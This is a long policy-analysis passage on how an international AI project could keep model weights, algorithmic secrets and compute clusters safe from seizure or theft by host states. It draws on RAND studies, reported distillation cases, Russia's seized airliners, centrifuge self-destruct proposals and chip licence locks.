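RAND published the standard study of this problem in 2024 and called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, summarized it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights. The study defined five security levels. The first keeps out amateurs, the third is aimed at organized criminals and insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that is a priority target of a leading state.

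No developer publishes its level. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing the second level and moving on to the third, with a few starting on the fourth. RAND also found that developers might be unable to keep determined states out without government help, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025).

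That finding is a problem for an international owner. An American company can ask the American government for help against foreign spies. At an internationally owned site, the government best placed to help would be the host, which is also the government most able to copy the weights. The host's police guard the gate and its engineers may maintain the power supply and cables, so the site's security would have to work against a state whose people already have a reason to be there.

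There is little public evidence that states have stolen model weights. At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked five American companies for records of attempts to access their weights. Few cases of stolen weights were known at that point, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. This is only slightly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, and a company that discovered a theft might not announce it.

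### Where to keep the weights

The owner of several balanced sites has to decide which of them will hold the model.

When every site holds the full weights, each host has a working site to fall back on if a rival seizes the site on its territory, which is the purpose of balancing. But each host also has an opportunity to copy the model. If each site has a 10 percent chance of a leak in a given year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is 19 percent with two sites and 65 percent with ten.

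A leak to another host matters even though every host already has the same model, because a host with its own copy can run it on private clusters that the owner doesn't control. By the earlier figures, the United States has about seven times as many chips as China, so if both governments copied the model, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. The balance would then depend on all the chips in each country, and equal shared sites would do little to keep the two sides level.

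Security specialists would generally prefer to keep the weights at one site, because there would be fewer machines to guard and fewer people with access. But the other sites would have chips and no model to run on them, and one host could again take everything. Moving the weights to a neutral country would only let a different government seize them.

**Split or encrypted weights.** *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to arrange a model so that nobody can run it without the consent of all the parties. One is to give each party a different part of the weights. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), by Martic, Leike and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, tested how hard it would be for one party to rebuild the missing part. Using image recognition and video games, the researchers gave the party the full training data and some of the weights, then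 measured how much training it needed to restore the model's performance. The difficulty depended less on how many weights were missing than on which ones, so two hosts with half the weights each might not be equally far from a working model. Martic and colleagues thought splitting might be useful where training is very expensive, as it is for frontier models.

A newer design, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), also gives each participant only part of the model. It keeps changing the weights, without changing the model's answers, so that parts collected at different times don't fit together. The design assumes that no participant, or group acting together, has anything close to the total computing power required. That assumption may be reasonable for a network of many small companies, but it fails for two rival states that each host half the machines.

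Splitting the model between sites also slows it down. If two sites 10,000 kilometers apart each hold half of it, every token requires a round trip of about a tenth of a second, so a single task can't produce more than about ten tokens a second. The sites could keep their chips busy by handling many tasks at once, but each user would still get a slow answer.

Encryption avoids the delay because each site can hold the full weights in encrypted form. The owner can split the key into shares and require a minimum number of them to unlock the model. Suppose two rival blocs hold two shares each. If two shares are enough, either bloc can unlock the model alone. If three are required, neither can, so when one bloc seizes a site, the other can't use the model either. Giving a fifth share to a neutral country solves this, because that country can combine its share with those of whichever bloc has kept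 the treaty. A neutral country is much safer as a keyholder than as a host, since its share is useless on its own and it needs no data center.

Encryption protects the weights only until someone uses them. Chips normally need the weights in readable form to run the model, and a host with access to the machines could try to read them there. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but far too slow for a frontier model. The practical alternative is a sealed area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, that unlocks the weights internally and reports what software it is running. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack, called TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors that offer this protection. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a host has. Encrypted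 weights would therefore be only as safe as the hardware, and whoever designed the hardware would have to persuade every member state that it contained no back door.

Another approach is to reduce the motive for theft. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill suggests that countries outside the project should benefit from it, so that they have less reason to steal weights or race. That should help with countries that mainly want the economic benefits, but less with a government that fears depending on someone else's model.

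### Extraction through ordinary use

A state can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs only a customer account, so the location of the weights doesn't matter.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns this kind of copying. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy ordinary customer might also reach. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

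In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA took up the complaint, naming those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They accused the six of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models.

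Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that China rejects the charge that its developers have distilled models unfairly. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, and the public can't check their account records. Large-scale distillation is still plausible, since two companies and three agencies have described similar methods. It is much less certain how much of China's progress distillation explains. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, himself said that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

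A shared project would have trouble preventing this because its members join to use the model. An owner can limit how many questions each member asks and look for suspicious patterns, but a government that uses the model across its whole civil service can collect a great many answers.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extended RAND's earlier work to these secrets. The experts thought some of the most important ideas in AI were compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers counted 44 ways to steal such secrets, and the experts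 rated spying through people as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

Stealing know-how can require little equipment. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential material about the company's AI chips and supercomputers into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year before Google found out. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

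A stolen training method can be worth more than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

At that rate, if two hosts have identical clusters but one is a year ahead in its methods, the more advanced host's cluster is worth about three of the other's. A treaty that balanced the chips but left the methods secret would therefore give the weaker side a strong reason to spy. If the less advanced host also had only a seventh of the chips, the effective gap would be about 21 to 1, and stealing a year's worth of methods would reduce it to about 7 to 1.

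The strictest protection that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe would be hard to combine with international ownership. Staff would need government clearance or something equivalent, and would work only at approved secure locations, under travel restrictions and perhaps living on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret areas. An international owner would have to decide whose clearance to accept. If it hired from rival states, as the consultants of 1946 wanted, each government would be vetting people the others had good reason to suspect of spying for it. Many good researchers would turn down the job under these restrictions, much as the consultants feared that good scientists wouldn't want to be inspectors.

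### What a copy is worth without chips

One reply is that stolen weights matter little to a state without enough compute. If so, balancing the chips across countries would still provide most of the protection.

The reply is weak for inference. On the earlier assumptions, one copy of a trillion-weight model runs on 16 H100 chips, or two standard servers, and handles 30 tasks at once. That would be enough for a small group that wanted the model to look for flaws in a power company's software. A large AI workforce would take far more chips, but China already has enough for one. If it used a tenth of its roughly two million H100-equivalents for a copied model, it could run about 12,500 copies. It could run the same number by seizing a site with 200,000 chips, but copying the file would not alert other states the way a seizure would.

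The reply is stronger for training. Suppose a thief wants to train a successor model with five times as much computing as Grok 3 took. On a cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger site, at the earlier utilization of 35 percent, this would take about 2.6 years. By then both the stolen model and its successor would be out of date.

But the copied weights already contain the results of the expensive early training, and the thief can train the model further to improve it at a particular task. If that further training took a tenth as much computing as training Grok 3 did, the same cluster could finish it in about 19 days.

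Better methods can also make up for missing chips. Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147.4, which is too close to show which model is better. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing to train, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. Moonshot also had six more months of published research to draw on and may have had help from distillation. Even so, the example suggests that a lead in chips does not reliably produce an equal lead in models.

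Lack of compute limits how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run and how quickly it can improve on the model, but does little to stop the thief from using what it has taken.

### How far behind the free models are

Many developers, especially in China, publish their weights for anyone to download. This limits the value of stealing weights, because a state that can wait for a free model of the same quality gains only time by stealing one.

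In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, with a gap of 8 points on its index, up from an earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

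The gap is probably wider for some of the abilities that matter most in a conflict. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly. All of these figures compare released models, and a developer may have a better one that it hasn't released.

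A lead of four to seven months is easily long enough to matter, since earlier estimates put the time to train a frontier model at two or three months and a cyberattack could take less. But a host that stole a model would have to use it quickly, and a rival that lost its access in a crisis could fall back on an open model that was only somewhat worse. Open models give states without a shared site a protection that the consultants' plan did not offer.

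But nobody guarantees that protection. Chinese companies could stop publishing their best weights whenever they or their government wished. If the American agencies are right about distillation, open models are close behind partly because their developers copy from closed ones, and better defenses against copying would widen the gap.

### What the planners of 1946 expected of secrets

The 1946 consultants divided the American lead into knowledge and physical facilities and expected both to spread. "Knowledge will become general," they wrote in their chapter on the transition (Atomic Archive text). Theory could travel by word of mouth, formula or written note, but they expected practical skill to spread more slowly. Even a country with all the theory would need a major program lasting many years to make bombs.

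The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not depend on lasting secrecy. It proposed releasing information in stages, as the Atomic Development Authority needed it. It drew on a committee of seven scientists that had already sorted the American secrets into three classes. The committee wanted to publish the first class at once and the second eventually, and to keep the third secret unless international control was working. By the end of the transition there would be no atomic secrets left. Until then, the American position would rest on "material things" and less and less on keeping others ignorant.

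This is a fairly good guide to algorithmic secrets. They leak, rivals rediscover them, and they are of little use without chips. An AI treaty could also release them in stages, beginning with the methods that members need to run the shared sites. That would remove the threefold advantage in the earlier example and some of the reason to spy.

Weights don't fit either of the consultants' categories. They are a finished product, like enriched uranium, but a note can't describe them and a thief needs no practical skill to copy them. An owner also can't release them in stages, because half the file may not work, and once the host has all of it, the owner has nothing left to withhold.

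The consultants also had a safeguard that no AI proposal has yet matched. They could tolerate general knowledge because the Authority would control the world's uranium, so a state that knew how to build a bomb would lack the material. The nearest AI equivalent to the ore is chips, and on the figures for May 2026, more than 16 million H100-equivalents in the United States and China were outside any shared scheme, all of them able to run a copied model.

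## Whether a seized cluster could be made to run down or lock

Nobody can switch off a copied file, but a host that seizes the chips has to keep them working, and much of what they need comes from abroad. If the owner or its allies could cut off those supplies quickly enough, the cluster would fail before it gave the host an advantage. They could also build in a lock that stops the machines from running without outside permission.

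### What the host would have to replace

Cutting off electricity would disable a seized cluster fastest, since chips stop within moments of losing power. But the host usually supplies the site from its own grid, and a government that has just broken a treaty would probably cut off other customers before it let the chips stop. The owner could threaten the power only if the site ran on electricity or gas from across a border, and even then the neighboring country would have to turn off the supply.

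The owner can withdraw its engineers on the day of the seizure. Meta's account of training Llama 3 in 2024 suggests what the host would then face. In 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults stopped the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 200,000 chips would stop about every 15 minutes. But Meta's software handled almost all the faults, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Losing the recovery software would therefore hurt the host more than losing the engineers. If the owner kept this software on its own servers abroad, the host would have to write a replacement before it could finish a long run. This is probably the quickest loss that an owner unable to lock the cluster could impose.

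Withholding software updates would take longer to have an effect. The installed programs would keep running, and the host would have no newer chips that needed newer versions. But the host would miss security fixes, and rival states would have strong reason to attack the site over the network.

The United States could stop deliveries of replacement chips almost at once, because American companies design most of them, but the host state would notice only as the chips in the seized cluster failed.

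### How slowly chips wear out

If a constant fraction of the surviving chips fails each year, the number still working after *t* years is:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−*kt*)

*N*₀ is the number of chips at the time of the seizure and *k* is the yearly failure rate. Meta's record gives a rough value for *k*. Faulty chips caused 148 of the stoppages, and failures in the chips' memory caused another 72. Those 220 failures among 16,384 chips in 54 days amount to about 9 percent a year. The rate of permanent loss may be lower, since some of those chips probably worked again after a restart.

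Wear alone is far too slow to protect the other states. The upper estimate for training a model the size of Grok 3 is 11 weeks. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, the host would lose 1.9 percent of its chips in that time, or about 3,800 out of 200,000. Chips usually sit in servers of eight, and if the host could not move good chips from one server to another, a single failure might idle all eight. The loss would then be about 14 percent, and the run would take roughly a week longer.

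A cluster that cannot grow falls behind its rivals much faster than it wears out. The table assumes that the seized site was the world's largest and that the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

| Time since seizure | Chips still working | Size compared with the largest site |
|---|---|---|
| 11 weeks | 98% | 76% |
| 7 months | 95% | 47% |
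| 1 year | 91% | 28% |
| 2 years | 84% | 8% |

The last column measures the host's place in a race, which might slow down if the seizure led to war. It also leaves out improvements in methods. If new methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, and the host could learn them, a frozen cluster would do about 2.6 times as much useful work after a year as on the day of the seizure. The cluster would fall further behind the largest sites but become more dangerous to everyone without one.

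### Russia's stranded airliners

Russia's airlines show how long a government can keep seized machines running without their makers' support. In March 2022 President Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines keep aircraft leased from foreign companies. The lawyer Le Marquer cites estimates of 400 to 600 aircraft, worth $10 billion to $13 billion. Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts, and some experts predicted that Russian commercial aviation would last two weeks, according to DW's *Sanctions* (2022).

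Three years later, the owners of 147 of these aircraft were still in the High Court in London, claiming on insurance policies worth more than $4.5 billion (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, 2025). Most of the planes were still carrying passengers in Russia, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

The airlines began by stripping some planes to repair others. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023) estimates, without precise data, that this involved 25 to 30 percent of the fleet. An analyst told the newspaper that the practice slowed in 2023 as imports through middlemen grew. Salisbury's *Wings Still Clipped* (2025), a study for King's College London, traces those imports. S7, the largest private airline, had bought about 90 percent of its parts from the United States and Europe. That share fell to 3 percent as dealers in the United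 Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and the Maldives took over. Couriers carried an 11-kilogram navigation unit to Russia in suitcases, usually at about twice the market price.

The embargo did eventually hurt Russian airlines. Salisbury reports that malfunctions tripled in 2023, and HotNews.ro's *Companii aeriene din Rusia readuc în flotele lor avioane* cites a newspaper's count of more than 800 malfunctions that cancelled or cut short flights in the first eleven months of 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier. Info.sk's *Rusko* reports that by June 2026 the 11 largest airlines had grounded 130 of their 673 aircraft. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) reports that the state-controlled Aeroflot Group had kept most of its planes flying, while the other large airlines had lost the use of nearly 30 percent of theirs.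 S7 suffered most, with 32 modern Airbus jets grounded because of engine trouble. In October Moscow asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance.

Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026) says that having a fifth of a fleet grounded is about double the normal rate. On that basis, the embargo had idled an extra tenth of the planes in a little over four years, or 2 to 3 percent a year. The true figure is higher if airlines have scrapped planes that these counts leave out. Wide-body jets have fared worse. Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät* reports that fewer than 60 of 93 were in use by February 2026, close to the number the transport ministry had expected for 2030.

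A seized cluster would probably be easier to keep running than Russia's airliners in some respects. The host could run every chip until it broke, because a chip failure only wastes computing time, while an engine failure can kill people. The host would also need to keep the cluster running for months, whereas Russia has had to keep its planes flying for years. The newest racks of chips may be harder to repair than older servers, as S7's newest jets were harder to repair than older ones, but a government would send scarce parts and engineers to its most important site, much as Aeroflot seems to have had priority in Russia.

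### Centrifuges built to break

If withholding supplies is too slow, the owner can build a shutdown mechanism into the machines. Sir John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed this for Iran in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006). They took up an option from the IAEA's 2005 expert report and suggested an enrichment plant on Iranian soil that Iran and Western governments would own and run together.

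*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward, sets out terms for a multilateral partnership to enrich uranium in Iran. Iran would lease its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else. The partnership would lease up to about 50,000 centrifuges from the European company Urenco and install them in batches over seven years or more. Opaque casings would hide the sensitive parts, and only Urenco's nationals would handle them. Non-Iranians would make up most of every shift. The centrifuges would contain self-destruct mechanisms "to deter and spoil expropriation."

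Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, quotes a longer article in Jane's Intelligence Review that explained the mechanism. A centrifuge's rotor normally spins for years without a break. The makers could design the bearing under it so that stopping the rotor to convert the plant to bomb material would ruin the bearing, or even smash the rotor into its casing. The bearing was so hard to make that Iran would need many years of development before it could use the machines again. This mattered because the plant, at five million SWU a year and with the figures used earlier for Iran's program, could in theory have enriched enough natural uranium for nearly three bombs a day.

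Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006) that Iran could nationalize the plant and throw out the inspectors, though he thought this unlikely. He called the idea of a self-destruct mechanism "too clever by half" and asked for a real example of a large industrial plant that had one. He half-seriously suggested removing some of the earth above the plant instead, so that an airstrike could reach it.

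Thomson and Forden conceded that expropriation was feasible, but their better argument was that it made little sense. If Iran were determined to build bombs, it would do better to refuse the scheme than to seize the property of powerful governments and reveal that it was racing to build a weapon. Thomson argued in a letter two years later that the casings would also make the machines harder to copy.

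Nobody built the plant, so the mechanism was never tested. The closest evidence comes from a different method, in which technicians disable a state's equipment by agreement and leave the pieces in the country. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), North Korea reversed many such steps faster than expected, and the Institute for Science and International Security could not find a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to reverse. Ruining a part that the host cannot make should disable the equipment for longer. But a trigger protects only against the misuse its designers foresaw, and a host that holds the machine can look for other ways to misuse it.

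### The reported off-switch in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could remotely disable its most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits, and only ASML makes them. According to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this after American officials had raised the danger of an invasion, and the Netherlands ran simulations of one. The account rests on unnamed sources. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that buys most of the machines, declined to comment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the shutdown.

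A remote switch may add less than it seems to when a machine already depends on specialist technicians. Evertiq's *ASML* says that each of the company's machines needs many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay after an invasion, and that the machines would stop without them. AI chips need much less care. Once configured, a cluster can run for hours or days between interventions, so its owner would have to rely more heavily on the switch.

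Taiwan's government and TSMC also want the machines to be useless to an invader, so the host supports the lock. An AI treaty would need a lock that works even when the host opposes it. A lock also removes only the reward for using the machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that China might still attack to deprive the United States of advanced chips. Similarly, a host could trigger the lock to deny a rival its share of a common site.

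### Licences that run out

A host can defeat a remote off switch by cutting the cables before the shutdown message arrives. An expiring licence avoids this problem because the chip needs messages to keep running. The owner signs a permit with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature. Each permit covers a fixed period or amount of computing, and when it runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new one arrives. Somebody could deliver the permits by hand, so the site would not need a live connection.

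The longer the permit, the more computing a host could do after a seizure. It would gain the most by seizing the site just after a renewal. On 200,000 chips, a 30-day permit would then let it complete about 39 percent of a Grok 3-sized run at the slower of the speeds estimated earlier, a weekly permit 9 percent, and a daily permit a little over 1 percent. If the owner renewed a seventh of the chips each day instead of all of them once a week, the host would get roughly half as much from a weekly permit. But a run with one week left at the time of the seizure could come close to finishing, and the host could use a model already on the site until the permits expired.

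Short-lived permits also mean more accidental shutdowns. If permits had to be renewed daily, a severed cable, a strike or a hacked signing office would shut the cluster down within a day.

The think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security described this kind of licensing in 2024. In 2025, James Petrie proposed putting thousands of independent off-switches into each chip, each checking permits for itself, so that the rest would still work if someone defeated a few. This is still only a design, and no chipmaker is publicly known to sell a large AI chip with such a lock. Weaker versions exist in ordinary software. For example, Nvidia's programs for sharing one chip among several users slow down when they cannot confirm a licence. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

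All these designs rely on the chip to enforce a rule on the people who hold it. They can work very well against a customer who bought a few servers through a middleman. But a state that has seized a site has laboratories, experts and time, and it could ruin 2,000 chips while studying them and lose only 1 percent of its stock. If it learned a method that worked on every chip of the same model, it could use the whole cluster.

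A temporary lock could still be enough. According to the table above, if the host needed a year to defeat the lock, its site would by then be about a quarter the size of the largest. A lock that held for three months would give a slow coalition as much time to respond as Britain and France took to invade Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal.

### Keys that several states hold

If one company or government signed the permits, it could shut down every other member's site, and hosts would fear a shutdown as much as the owner feared a seizure. The treaty could instead divide the signing key so that, for example, any three of five holders could renew a permit. With two holders in each bloc and one in a neutral country, neither bloc could keep a seized site running or shut a site down without the neutral holder's help.

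The mathematics for splitting a signature in this way is well established, and something similar protects the internet's address book. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, signs the master key at ceremonies every few months, and at least three of seven trusted volunteers from around the world must take part. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of them from traveling, ICANN signed nine months of keys in advance. That was a sensible precaution, but if a treaty body did the same, a host that seized a cluster could run it for nine months. ICANN also keeps its equipment in two buildings in the United States, so its system has a host country too.

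Balancing was meant to work even if the international owner collapsed. If shared keys locked every site, a collapse would leave nobody to renew the permits, and all the sites would stop together. That would remove most of the reward for seizing first, much as the threat of bombing did in the earlier game. But the hosts would not be equally good at defeating the lock, so identical sites would not be balanced. A country whose companies designed the chips would have a large head start, and its rivals would expect that.

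### Location checks and sealed chips

Location checks have advanced furthest in legislation and commercial products. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks on advanced chips for export, and that July the White House's AI plan recommended exploring them. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

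Location checks would catch smuggled chips and help inspectors keep count of each side's total. They would do almost nothing against a host seizure, because the seized chips stay at their approved address. A check could at most show that the host had moved the chips or stopped responding, and by then the seizure would already be widely known.

Sealed hardware is meant to protect the other locks. Banks have long used small devices that erase their secret keys when someone opens the case. A 2025 proposal by Petrie and colleagues, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put an AI chip and a separate supervising processor inside such an enclosure, and would let several states inspect the supervisor's design and agree on its rules. Protecting one small device in a guarded bank is much easier than protecting hundreds of thousands of hot chips that technicians must reach and repair. A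 host that has seized a site also has all the physical access that an attack like TEE.fail needs. An enclosure can delay tampering and leave evidence of it, but that evidence is of little use when the host has seized the site openly.

### Whether a host would accept the lock

The closest precedent for a lock against the host is the permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons. From 1962 the United States fitted these locks to weapons it kept in allied countries, partly so that the host's forces could not use them without American permission. West Germany, Italy and Turkey wanted American protection, so they accepted weapons they could not fire alone. In 1959, however, Charles de Gaulle had refused to have American nuclear weapons on French soil unless France controlled them, and France tested its own the following year. The dispute over control did not cause the French program,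 which was already well under way, but it shows that a proud government with an alternative may refuse foreign control.

Iran had some reason to distrust foreign control too. It had invested in European enrichment under the Shah, and the Europeans abandoned the agreement after the 1979 revolution. Iran waited more than a decade for compensation, according to the Stimson Center's *Broken Past, Broken Promises Make No Uranium Enrichment a Deal Breaker*. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, it turned to the black market for centrifuges because it feared an Iraqi bomb. Even so, Arms Control Wonk reported that Iran's chief negotiator, Ali Larijani, spoke favorably in 2006 of a consortium with foreign partners. Thomson and Forden expected Iranians to split over their plan, with those who wanted a bomb preferring no scheme at all. They saw an advantage in that, since refusing the offer would be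 evidence of a government's intentions. A refusal would be weaker evidence if the government had been cut off before.

A powerful state can also accept sealed machines it does not control. The Washington Institute cites Urenco's plant in the United States, where foreigners run the technology behind closed doors. The United States risked little by agreeing, because it had its own enrichment technology and thousands of nuclear weapons.

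China's behavior is the best guide to how a rival would respond to locks on AI chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, citing American proposals for location tracking. The government then discouraged companies from buying the chip, even though Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's products. If Beijing reacts this way to the prospect of location tracking in chips its companies buy, it would not easily accept a lock that lets Washington or a committee turn off a cluster on its soil.

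How far a host can resist depends on whether it can do without the owner. Russia wanted to replace its Western airliners with Russian-built ones, but its factories delivered only one of the 15 planned for 2025. Most countries are in a weaker position with AI chips than Russia was with aircraft, and a Gulf state that cannot get advanced chips any other way might accept a lock as a condition of getting them. China could refuse and go on building with Huawei's chips, although it would fall further behind. The United States could refuse and lose almost nothing. Locks would therefore be easiest to impose on the hosts whose seizure of a cluster would matter least to the balance.

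The two great powers might each agree to give up free use of their own site in return for the power to lock the other's. But most American chips would still be outside the shared site and not covered by this bargain, and a government that feared the committee would do its most important work on them.
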